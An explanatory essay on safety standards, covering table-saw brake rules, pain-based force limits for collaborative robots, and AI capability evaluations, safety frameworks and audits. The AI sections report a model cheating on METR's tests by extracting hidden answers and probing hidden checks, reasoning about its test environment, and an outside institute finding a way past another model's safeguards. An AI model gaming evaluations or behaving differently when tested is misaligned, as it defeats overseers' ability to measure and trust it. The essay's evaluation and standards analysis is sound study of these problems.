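The law avoids unnecessary regulation where a voluntary standard works, but it also gives manufacturers a way to resist a stronger measure. They can adopt a weaker one, follow it, and argue that the regulator should wait for the results. PTI argued along these lines when it cited the 2017 study as confirmation that the voluntary process was working. Results take years to appear because a bench saw lasts about ten years and a cabinet saw about 24. The guard requirement took effect in 2010, and in 2023 the CPSC was still defending its finding that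 the guards had failed.

Manufacturers also helped keep the voluntary standard limited to guards by voting against the brake at UL, and could then cite that standard as the reason a federal rule was unnecessary. The new guards came a few years after Gass's petition, but the timing does not prove that manufacturers introduced them to avoid a mandate. Manufacturers had reason to add riving knives anyway, because the knives reduce kickback.

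The CPSC twice proposed a rule despite this obstacle, so the voluntary standard delayed a mandate but did not by itself prevent one. The mandate failed after the commission's membership changed. Keller and Heckman's *CPSC Withdraws Lithium-Ion Battery Rulemaking* (2025) recounts that the agency went from five members to two within weeks that spring. The remaining members, Feldman and Douglas Dziak, were both critics of SawStop.

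In August 2025 the CPSC announced that it was dropping the table saw rule along with several others. Feldman, by then acting chairman, said the agency would not spend resources on rules that limited consumer choice or gave "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". SawStop's parent company is German. The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on 29 September, 22 years after the petition. Any new attempt at a rule would have to start with a new proposal.

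Buyers can still choose a saw with a brake. In 2023 the cheapest SawStop cost $900, about seven times as much as the cheapest bench saw.

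## Robots that work beside people

Some factories began running industrial robots without fences around 2008, before anyone had systematically measured how hard a robot could press on a person without causing pain. Users therefore had no sound figure to test these robots against. The table saw industry, by contrast, eventually had an agreed test for blade brakes, although no standard required saws to pass it.

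An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that welds, lifts or assembles parts. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is one that shares its workspace with people.

### Why robots stood behind fences

*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) traces the fences to an older principle of workplace safety, keeping people physically apart from moving machinery. A fence requires no knowledge of the human body, since a robot cannot injure someone it cannot reach. But it stops a worker and a robot from handling the same part, and it can block the view of the process. Partly for that reason, people tampered with the safety devices on conventional robots, which repeatedly caused accidents. Manufacturers developed cobots mainly to save money, though the robots can also take over heavy lifting.

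A robot can limit its force by comparing the load on its motors or joints with the expected load. If something resists the arm, the controller stops the arm. Makers also keep the arm light and round off its casing. The robot can still hit somebody, because it detects a collision only once contact has begun. Its users therefore need to know how much force is acceptable, which depends on the part of the body it hits.

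### The robot at Linatex

In December 2008 Linatex, a Danish supplier of technical plastics and rubber, bought a robot arm to tend a computer-controlled machine tool. According to the arm's manufacturer, Universal Robots, Linatex placed it beside employees instead of in a safety cage and programmed it through a touch screen without previous experience. In a press release ten years later, Universal Robots said that its co-founder Esben Østergaard had delivered the robot himself and that Linatex was still using one of the company's collaborative robots.

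The company calls this the world's first cobot installation. Its account is advertising. Ten years of use by one customer is also little evidence of how hard the arm could have hit someone.

### Judging each installation separately

Under the EU's Machinery Directive, whoever builds a machine must assess its risks, reduce them and declare that it meets the law's safety requirements. For a robot, this is usually the job of the integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper and sets it up for a task. The integrator lists the ways the arm, gripper or workpiece could strike or trap somebody and judges how likely and how severe each would be. It then reduces the risks by changing the design, slowing the robot or adding guards.

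ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, required users to make contact as unlikely as possible. Under the standard, trapping a person was never an accepted part of the work. But integrators could not rule out contact, and the standard gave them little guidance on judging any that remained. Its 2006 edition set the same limit for every part of the body, 150 newtons of static force (about the weight of 15 kilograms) or 80 watts of power. The 2011 edition dropped these figures.

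By then the research institute of the German accident insurers had published guideline limits for contact force and pressure, based on a literature review. The limits were meant to prevent bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton. Muttray and colleagues considered them only a rough guide, because researchers knew so little about the effects of such contacts. This kind of assessment covers the actual tool and task, but the worker's safety depended on the integrator's judgement, and two integrators could reasonably disagree about the same robot.

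### The pain study at Mainz

A literature study in 2010 found no systematic, standardised measurements of how much pressure causes pain at different points on the body. The accident insurers, which pay for workplace injuries, funded the missing research through their umbrella body, DGUV. Harvard's malpractice insurer had similarly backed the review of anaesthesia accidents.

Muttray's team at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. They chose 29 points on the body after discussing them with robot experts on the German standards committee. They left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because it is especially sensitive, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

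At each point, a machine pressed a square plunger, 14 mm across with rounded edges, against the skin. Vacuum mattresses and a jig held the subject still while the force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*. The subject pushed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into pain, and the plunger withdrew. The team took three measurements at every point, usually spread over two days.

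The researchers recorded both the total force and the highest local pressure under the plunger, because a small or sharp object can hurt at a low force. Pressure was much harder to measure. The first pressure-sensitive film creased, and volunteers felt the creases as sharp points, which made their pain thresholds look too low. The team had to develop a new film with 184 sensor cells, and the main study started six months late. The new film could not cover the corners of the plunger, where pressure tended to be high, so the researchers estimated the pressure there.

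The force at which people felt pain varied widely. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but a tenth of subjects felt pain at 35 or less and another tenth only at 102 or more. Over the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons. Women had lower force thresholds than men, metalworkers tended to have higher ones than other people, and age made little difference.

The plunger caused 16 slight bruises in 12,047 measurements, and none appeared after the first measurement at a point. Muttray and colleagues concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for trapping and crushing forces in healthy people, but they warned against applying this to people who are ill.

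### From the laboratory to the standard

The team presented interim results to the German and international standards committees. The research led some companies to make their robots safer before any committee set a limit. By October 2014, they had replaced sharp-edged tools with rounded ones because they had heard that local pressure would matter for future limits.

ISO published its first detailed limits in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which ISO can issue when a subject is not ready for a full standard. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the drafters selected specific pressure values from the Mainz data. The limits on total force came mainly from older literature.

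Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the requirements for collaborative robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the complete application. The European version of Part 2, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), replaced the 2011 edition. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the older text only implied that it covered the workpiece and the intended use, while the new one covers them explicitly. This matters because an arm that is harmless when empty can be dangerous when it holds a knife. Machine Design also expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard.

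The technical specification came out about seven years after Linatex installed its robot, and the full standard about 16 years after.

### From a force limit to a speed

A limit in newtons does not tell a programmer how fast the arm may move. ISO/TS 15066 converts force into speed with a simple model, in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the soft tissue between them is a spring. In a collision, the spring absorbs the energy of their relative motion:

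½ × μ × v² = F² ÷ (2k)

Here v is the relative speed, F the greatest force and k the stiffness of the spring. The term μ combines the mass of the body part, m_H, with the effective mass of the robot, m_R:

μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries. Solving the first equation for speed gives

v_max = F_max ÷ √(μ × k)

The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. The force limit is 140 newtons for lasting contact, such as trapping, and 280 newtons for a brief impact. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 10 kg, so μ is 0.566 kg and the permitted speed is 280 ÷ √(0.566 × 75,000), or about 1.36 metres per second.

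A narrow edge may reach the pressure limit before the force limit. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the pressure limit is 190 newtons per square centimetre, or 380 in an impact. Multiplying the pressure limit by the contact area gives the force to use in the formula.

| Contact with the hand | Greatest force | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad surface, hand free to move | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
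| Edge touching 0.5 cm², hand free | 190 N | 0.92 m/s |
| Edge touching 0.2 cm², hand free | 76 N | 0.37 m/s |
| Broad surface, hand pinned against a bench | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |

In the last row the hand cannot recoil, so μ is the robot's full 10 kg. The calculation ignores the motors' continuing push, and if the hand stays trapped, the force must fall to 140 newtons. The formula also assumes even pressure across the contact area, but the Mainz team found peaks near the plunger's edges. So the result is a first estimate, which the integrator should check by measuring the actual contact.

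Limits of this kind work like a performance standard and allow safer designs to move faster. Replacing the narrowest edge listed in the table with a broad, rounded surface would let the arm move almost four times as fast.

### Whether pain is the right limit

Some researchers consider the limit too strict because pain can begin well before injury. Demaitre (2016) reported in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* that a German institute was deliberately hitting volunteers to find more meaningful limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that, in 40 men, the average force at which pain began ranged from about 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part, while the most they could bear ranged from 90 to 430. Early experiments suggest that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the load that causes pain.

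Defenders of the pain limit reply that there are no accurate data on where mild injury begins, and that researchers are limited in how much they can injure volunteers to find out. Given that uncertainty, pain is a sensible place to start.

However, the published limits are less cautious than the term "pain threshold" suggests. The pressure limits are set at the 75th percentile of the Mainz results, so about three-quarters of the subjects had already felt pain at that level. For the index finger pad of the non-dominant hand, the limit is 270 newtons per square centimetre, but the median subject felt pain at 185. The reassuring result on bruises applied only up to each subject's own pain threshold. A permitted contact could be well above a sensitive worker's threshold, and the study did not test whether that is safe.

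### How solid the measurements are

A hundred people is a small sample for setting limits that factories use worldwide, although it was large for this kind of research. Some people declined to take part because they feared pain. Muttray and colleagues argued that this need not distort the results, since people who work with cobots, like the participants, are probably less anxious about minor knocks.

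Differences between laboratories are a more serious problem. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body. At nearly every point where the two studies can be compared, pain began at a lower pressure than in the Mainz study, typically about half as high. If anything, an all-male group should have had higher thresholds. The estimated corner pressures in the Mainz study may explain part of the gap. If the Korean figures are more accurate, some of the pressure limits are too high.

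*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a study of 37 people, also found that pain thresholds varied considerably with the contact conditions. Researchers were still examining the effect of contact size in 2026, when *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* compared plungers 7, 14 and 24 mm wide on 11 men.

The Mainz plunger also pressed slowly, whereas a moving robot may strike a person and bounce off. ISO/TS 15066 allows for this by doubling the limits for brief impacts. In later tests with blunt objects, the threshold for impacts was 1.1 to 2.7 times the threshold for slow pressure, depending on the body part, so doubling sets the limit too high for some parts and too low for others.

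Fraunhofer IFF (2019), which ran the collision tests, pointed out that most of the limits were provisional because the ISO committee had no complete and verified set when it published them. By 2019, the institute had finished three studies to help refine them. Publishing provisional limits was still reasonable, since cobots were already in use and integrators would otherwise have relied on even rougher figures.

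### Sharp tools and slow robots

The Mainz results do not apply to sharp tools, because the study used only a plunger with rounded edges, and a blade or jagged workpiece can cut skin at a very low force. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, explains that pressure limits are particularly important for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force limits usually matter for broad contact, such as with the robot's arm. If the integrator cannot round or pad a tool, they have to keep people away from it.

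Users also lose output when an arm must move slowly. They can let it run faster where nobody can reach it, or add sensors that slow or stop it when somebody approaches. Both options cost money, and fencing off part of the space loses some of the benefit of having a robot work beside people.

### What accident data can add

The published limits are based on laboratory measurements of pain and on older literature, with no accident record comparable to Sweden's figures for tractor overturns. Muttray and colleagues mention accidents that followed tampering with conventional robots but do not count them. A fair comparison between cobots and fenced robots would need the number of hours people spend near each. It would also need to count minor injuries, because force limits are supposed to turn serious collisions into minor ones. Employers often don't report minor injuries.

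## Capability evaluations by AI developers

AI developers began testing their models for dangerous abilities before anyone had agreed how to measure the danger. The factories that bought the first cobots faced a similar problem. In 2023, some developers began publishing rules for which safeguards they would apply depending on the test results. The European Union, California and New York have since put similar rules into law, or into a code that supports the law. These rules require developers to evaluate their models but let them choose the tests and decide which results are too dangerous.

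A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Developers run these tests mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that bases safeguards on the test results.

### From a test result to a safeguard

A developer first picks a danger and describes the ability that would make it serious. Developers call this description a capability threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

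Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they may instead ask the model about laboratory problems, or compare how well people do harmless laboratory work with and without its help. They also have to get the model's best performance, since it may fail a task only because the set-up was poor. This may mean giving it tools and several attempts, and switching off the filters that make it refuse. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes evaluations as a way to bring out a model's full capabilities, so that developers do not underestimate the risk.

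If the model crosses the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic screens users' questions and the model's answers with separate programs called classifiers. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from theft. Anthropic first applied these safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025.

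The decision still depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI's framework pairs a report on a model's capabilities with a report on its safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the link between the two was only a "guideline". The framework also did not specify the criteria OpenAI's internal advisory group would use to judge the risk. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Under the CPSC's proposed rule, a table saw would have failed if it cut deeper than 3.5 mm, but evaluators have no such figure for deciding whether a model would "significantly help" somebody.

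### Company policies and the Seoul pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The company promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. The policy described the nearer levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined. In its most demanding part, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

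In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped such documents would become voluntary industry standards or inform new laws. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its example within a few months by adopting broadly similar frameworks.

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework stating at what point it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

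To limit this freedom, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government. Twenty-one months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the companies' frameworks still varied substantially in scope and thresholds.

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework, more than half of them that year. Having one is therefore close to standard practice among leading developers, although they disagree about what it should contain.

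### Which practices entered the laws

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, the Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whereas the companies' frameworks depend on what a model can do. Training computation is a less precise indicator of danger, but developers can calculate it before anyone tests the model.

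Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No standards body had written such protocols, so the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. Signatories must write a safety framework and define risk tiers by what a model can do. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise must restrict it, withdraw it or keep it off the market. The Code also covers security and outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, so it had to show compliance with the Act by other means.

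California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do when a model reaches them. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose much the same duty from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped this ban when it amended the law to resemble California's.

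| Practice | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer writes a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer sets its own thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer must hold back if safeguards fall short | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text fixes the tests in advance | Yes | No | No | No |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic also claims this influence, and has an obvious interest in doing so, but the texts support the claim. California's thresholds, mitigations and published framework all have close equivalents in the company policies.

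Even Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. In October 2024 it instead required an argument, based on the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand, and that a predefined test could miss a new danger or be too strict. It also relaxed its testing schedule, because testing every three months had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations. Legislators who wanted to specify a test would have faced the same problem and taken longer to correct mistakes.

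### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

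Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. For now, it defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is probably when a company would be most tempted to weaken its own safety measures.

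In addition to competition, Anthropic cited thresholds that had proved far more ambiguous than it anticipated. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but conceded that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to do the same.

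The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its commitments. Some concluded that such commitments from any AI developer are worthless, which goes too far, since Anthropic built and kept the ASL-3 safeguards and credits the earlier policy with making it do so. But people rely on a promise to pause because it should hold when pausing is hard, and Anthropic removed the promise before reaching the capability levels at which it expected pausing to be hardest.

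OpenAI had also made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised OpenAI's framework for letting the level of risk it would tolerate vary with what other companies did, saying developers should set that level in advance.

California's law would not have prevented Anthropic's change, because it lets developers revise their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. The EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, is stricter. Signatories agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but they write the criteria for what is acceptable. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate documents, so its best-known policy no longer covers everything it has to do. Anthropic had revised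 that policy three more times by the end of May.

### Duties before standards in Europe

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that police use in investigations. Most of these are not frontier models, and the law treats them separately. The EU planned to have harmonised standards for high-risk systems ready before the duties applied. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities. Companies may instead interpret the law for themselves, according to *Standard Setting* by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that publishes a guide to the Act.

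IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing standards for the Act, missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and were then aiming for the end of 2026. A newsletter by Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the bodies' limited resources, and a committee that was one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards. Some of the Act's requirements also had no precedent in existing standards work.

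In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up their standards work. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, the bodies would publish it without a final vote and deal with any remaining comments in the next edition. A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. ISO normally skips the final vote too, but moving the drafting to a smaller group gives outsiders less chance to influence the text.

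The EU then postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The regulation attributes a "heavier than expected" compliance burden to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Job applicants rejected by an AI system will therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

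The FAA had also extended its 1975 deadline for ground proximity warning systems, but by then it had issued a technical standard, and the airlines' main problem was a shortage of equipment. European companies, by contrast, had almost no finished standards to follow.

The first standard arrived in the same month as the postponement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard for quality management systems. The standard sets out how a provider of high-risk AI should organise, document and control its work, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it applies for the purposes of the Act from 14 October 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC took part from the beginning. Consumer groups could rarely afford to do so on the American committees that Cheit studied.

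Neither EN 18286 nor the other standards the Commission has requested cover how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to request more standards, but these are meant to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. The Code remains the stopgap for general-purpose models. It does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, and nobody has yet written the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 mentions.

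International work is also at an early stage. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The European Commission asked for a separate European standard because the international one's goals and definitions did not match those of the EU AI Act. ISO and IEC have also been working on a series of standards for testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025 and a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* a year later. Both offer voluntary guidance that may improve how developers test models and report the results, but neither sets a level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

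### One model, three scores

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows why setting a capability level would be difficult. METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model itself can run. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

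The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

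| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

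A simple calculation shows how one scoring rule can have so large an effect. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A curve of this kind is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^s)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls. If s is 1, the equation rearranges to

H = t × p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a model attempts many 16-hour tasks. It solves 40 per cent of them honestly, cheats on 50 per cent and fails 10 per cent. If cheating counts as failure, p is 0.4 and the horizon is 10.7 hours. If the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts, p is 0.8 and the horizon is 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, p is 0.9 and the horizon is 144 hours. These figures are invented and the real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, but the three scoring rules produce a similar spread. The estimate is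 most sensitive when p is close to 1, because a few failures then determine the result.

There are reasonable arguments for counting cheating as failure, counting it as success, or excluding the attempts. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, because the model did not do the job. But a safety evaluator wants to know what the model could do, and a model that cheated might have completed the task legitimately under different instructions. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would have done so, although the attempt is evidence only that it can exploit the test, which may itself be a worrying skill. Excluding the attempts avoids both assumptions but loses evidence where it is most needed, and it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

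METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon test alone could not have supported it. The test had given METR better evidence about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That result supported METR's view that the model was a low-risk improvement.

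Stricter rules against cheating would help only partly. METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the software around the model also affect how often it cheats. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the evaluation environment. Unlike a tractor frame, which bends the same way in a laboratory as on a farm, a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it, and a standard would need some way to check for this.

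### The software around the model

Even without cheating, a score depends on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. For example, a harness that helps the model keep track of a long task can raise the score without any change to the model.

For a safety decision, a model's score with the best available harness matters most, since a user who wants to do harm will not choose weaker software. A standard that prescribed one harness would make results easy to compare, but the results could seriously understate what a model can do. If the standard allowed any harness, a developer that put little effort into the set-up would get a reassuringly low score. To prevent this, the EU Code requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they have.

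Some tests also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, was once among the most widely quoted measures of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark after an audit. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 138 problems made up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, so at least 16 per cent of all its problems were faulty. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training, which would have raised their scores, whereas the faulty tests would have lowered them. The size of either effect cannot be determined from a published score.

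OpenAI had an interest in the benchmark's reputation because the benchmark ranked OpenAI's models and the company had helped select its problems. The finding is more credible because OpenAI published the audit anyway. But by then the benchmark had been in use for well over a year, and a standard that cited it would have needed revision.

### What is ready to standardise

UL's engineers wanted a test that they could defend, repeat and run cheaply. Current capability evaluations have trouble meeting all three requirements. Anthropic can run its quick biology tests cheaply, but it can't defend the results as proof that a model is dangerous, and its laboratory trial took too long to inform decisions about the latest model. METR could presumably repeat its calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol and get the same three numbers, but it would still have to choose among them.

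Rapid progress also makes these evaluations difficult to standardize. METR published its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about four times as long under METR's usual scoring rule, and under the other two rules it was far longer than the tasks METR uses. ISO's default timetable allows up to 36 months to write a standard. If a committee fixed a set of tasks at the start, the newest models could probably do nearly all of them before the standard was published.

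Anthropic, which has run such tests under its own policy since 2023, has reached a similar view. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would prefer developers to make a strong argument for safety and independent bodies to judge it. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. ISO's early approach to cobots had the same weakness, because it left each integrator to judge what contact was acceptable.

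A standard for how developers report evaluations could come much sooner, because it does not require agreement on how much danger is acceptable. It could require a developer to state which version of the model it tested, whether the filters were on, which harness and instructions it used, how many attempts it allowed, and how it scored cheating. If the scoring rule changed the result substantially, the developer would have to publish the result under each rule, as METR did. Outsiders could then compare evaluations and see which methods predict what models do in ordinary use. A committee will need that evidence before it can set a threshold.

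## External audits of AI developers

AI developers run most capability evaluations on their own models, so outsiders usually have to trust the results and the company's account of its safeguards. In an external audit, a body outside the company checks these claims with access to non-public information. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Nobody had yet agreed what such an auditor should examine, how much information it should have access to, or what a company would have to do to pass. Several groups are trying to write a standard, and some of them include companies that would be audited.

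### Government testing before release

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test some frontier models before release if the developer agrees. Their staff can find weaknesses that the developer has missed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's specialists found a single method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build software that kept applying the method over a long exchange.

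AISI also measured how a model's skill at attacking simulated computer networks depended on how many tokens, or fragments of text, it was allowed to process. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so a test with a lower limit would have made the model look safer than it was. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, work by the two institutes led to improvements in the company's systems.

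But developers can decline external testing. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK's AISI, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The report, which The Next Web had not verified, described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic had given no reason when the story appeared. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, mentions concern in Whitehall and at AISI, and some British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

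Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, but with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. This limits misuse, but it also makes it harder for independent researchers to make up for a missing government test, because they cannot simply buy access and run their own.

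American testing is voluntary too. An executive order President Trump issued in June 2026 led to voluntary testing frameworks for what the government calls covered frontier models, according to Mondaq. In Britain, a parliamentary committee on human rights recommended in September that AISI be given a statutory basis, and OpenAI suggested that the institute play a central part in any new system of AI rules. But a statute would change little unless it also required developers to hand over their models.

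A pre-release test is narrower than an audit. It can show that a safeguard failed, but not whether the company stores its model weights securely or how managers responded to a bad result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally, which can also do harm.

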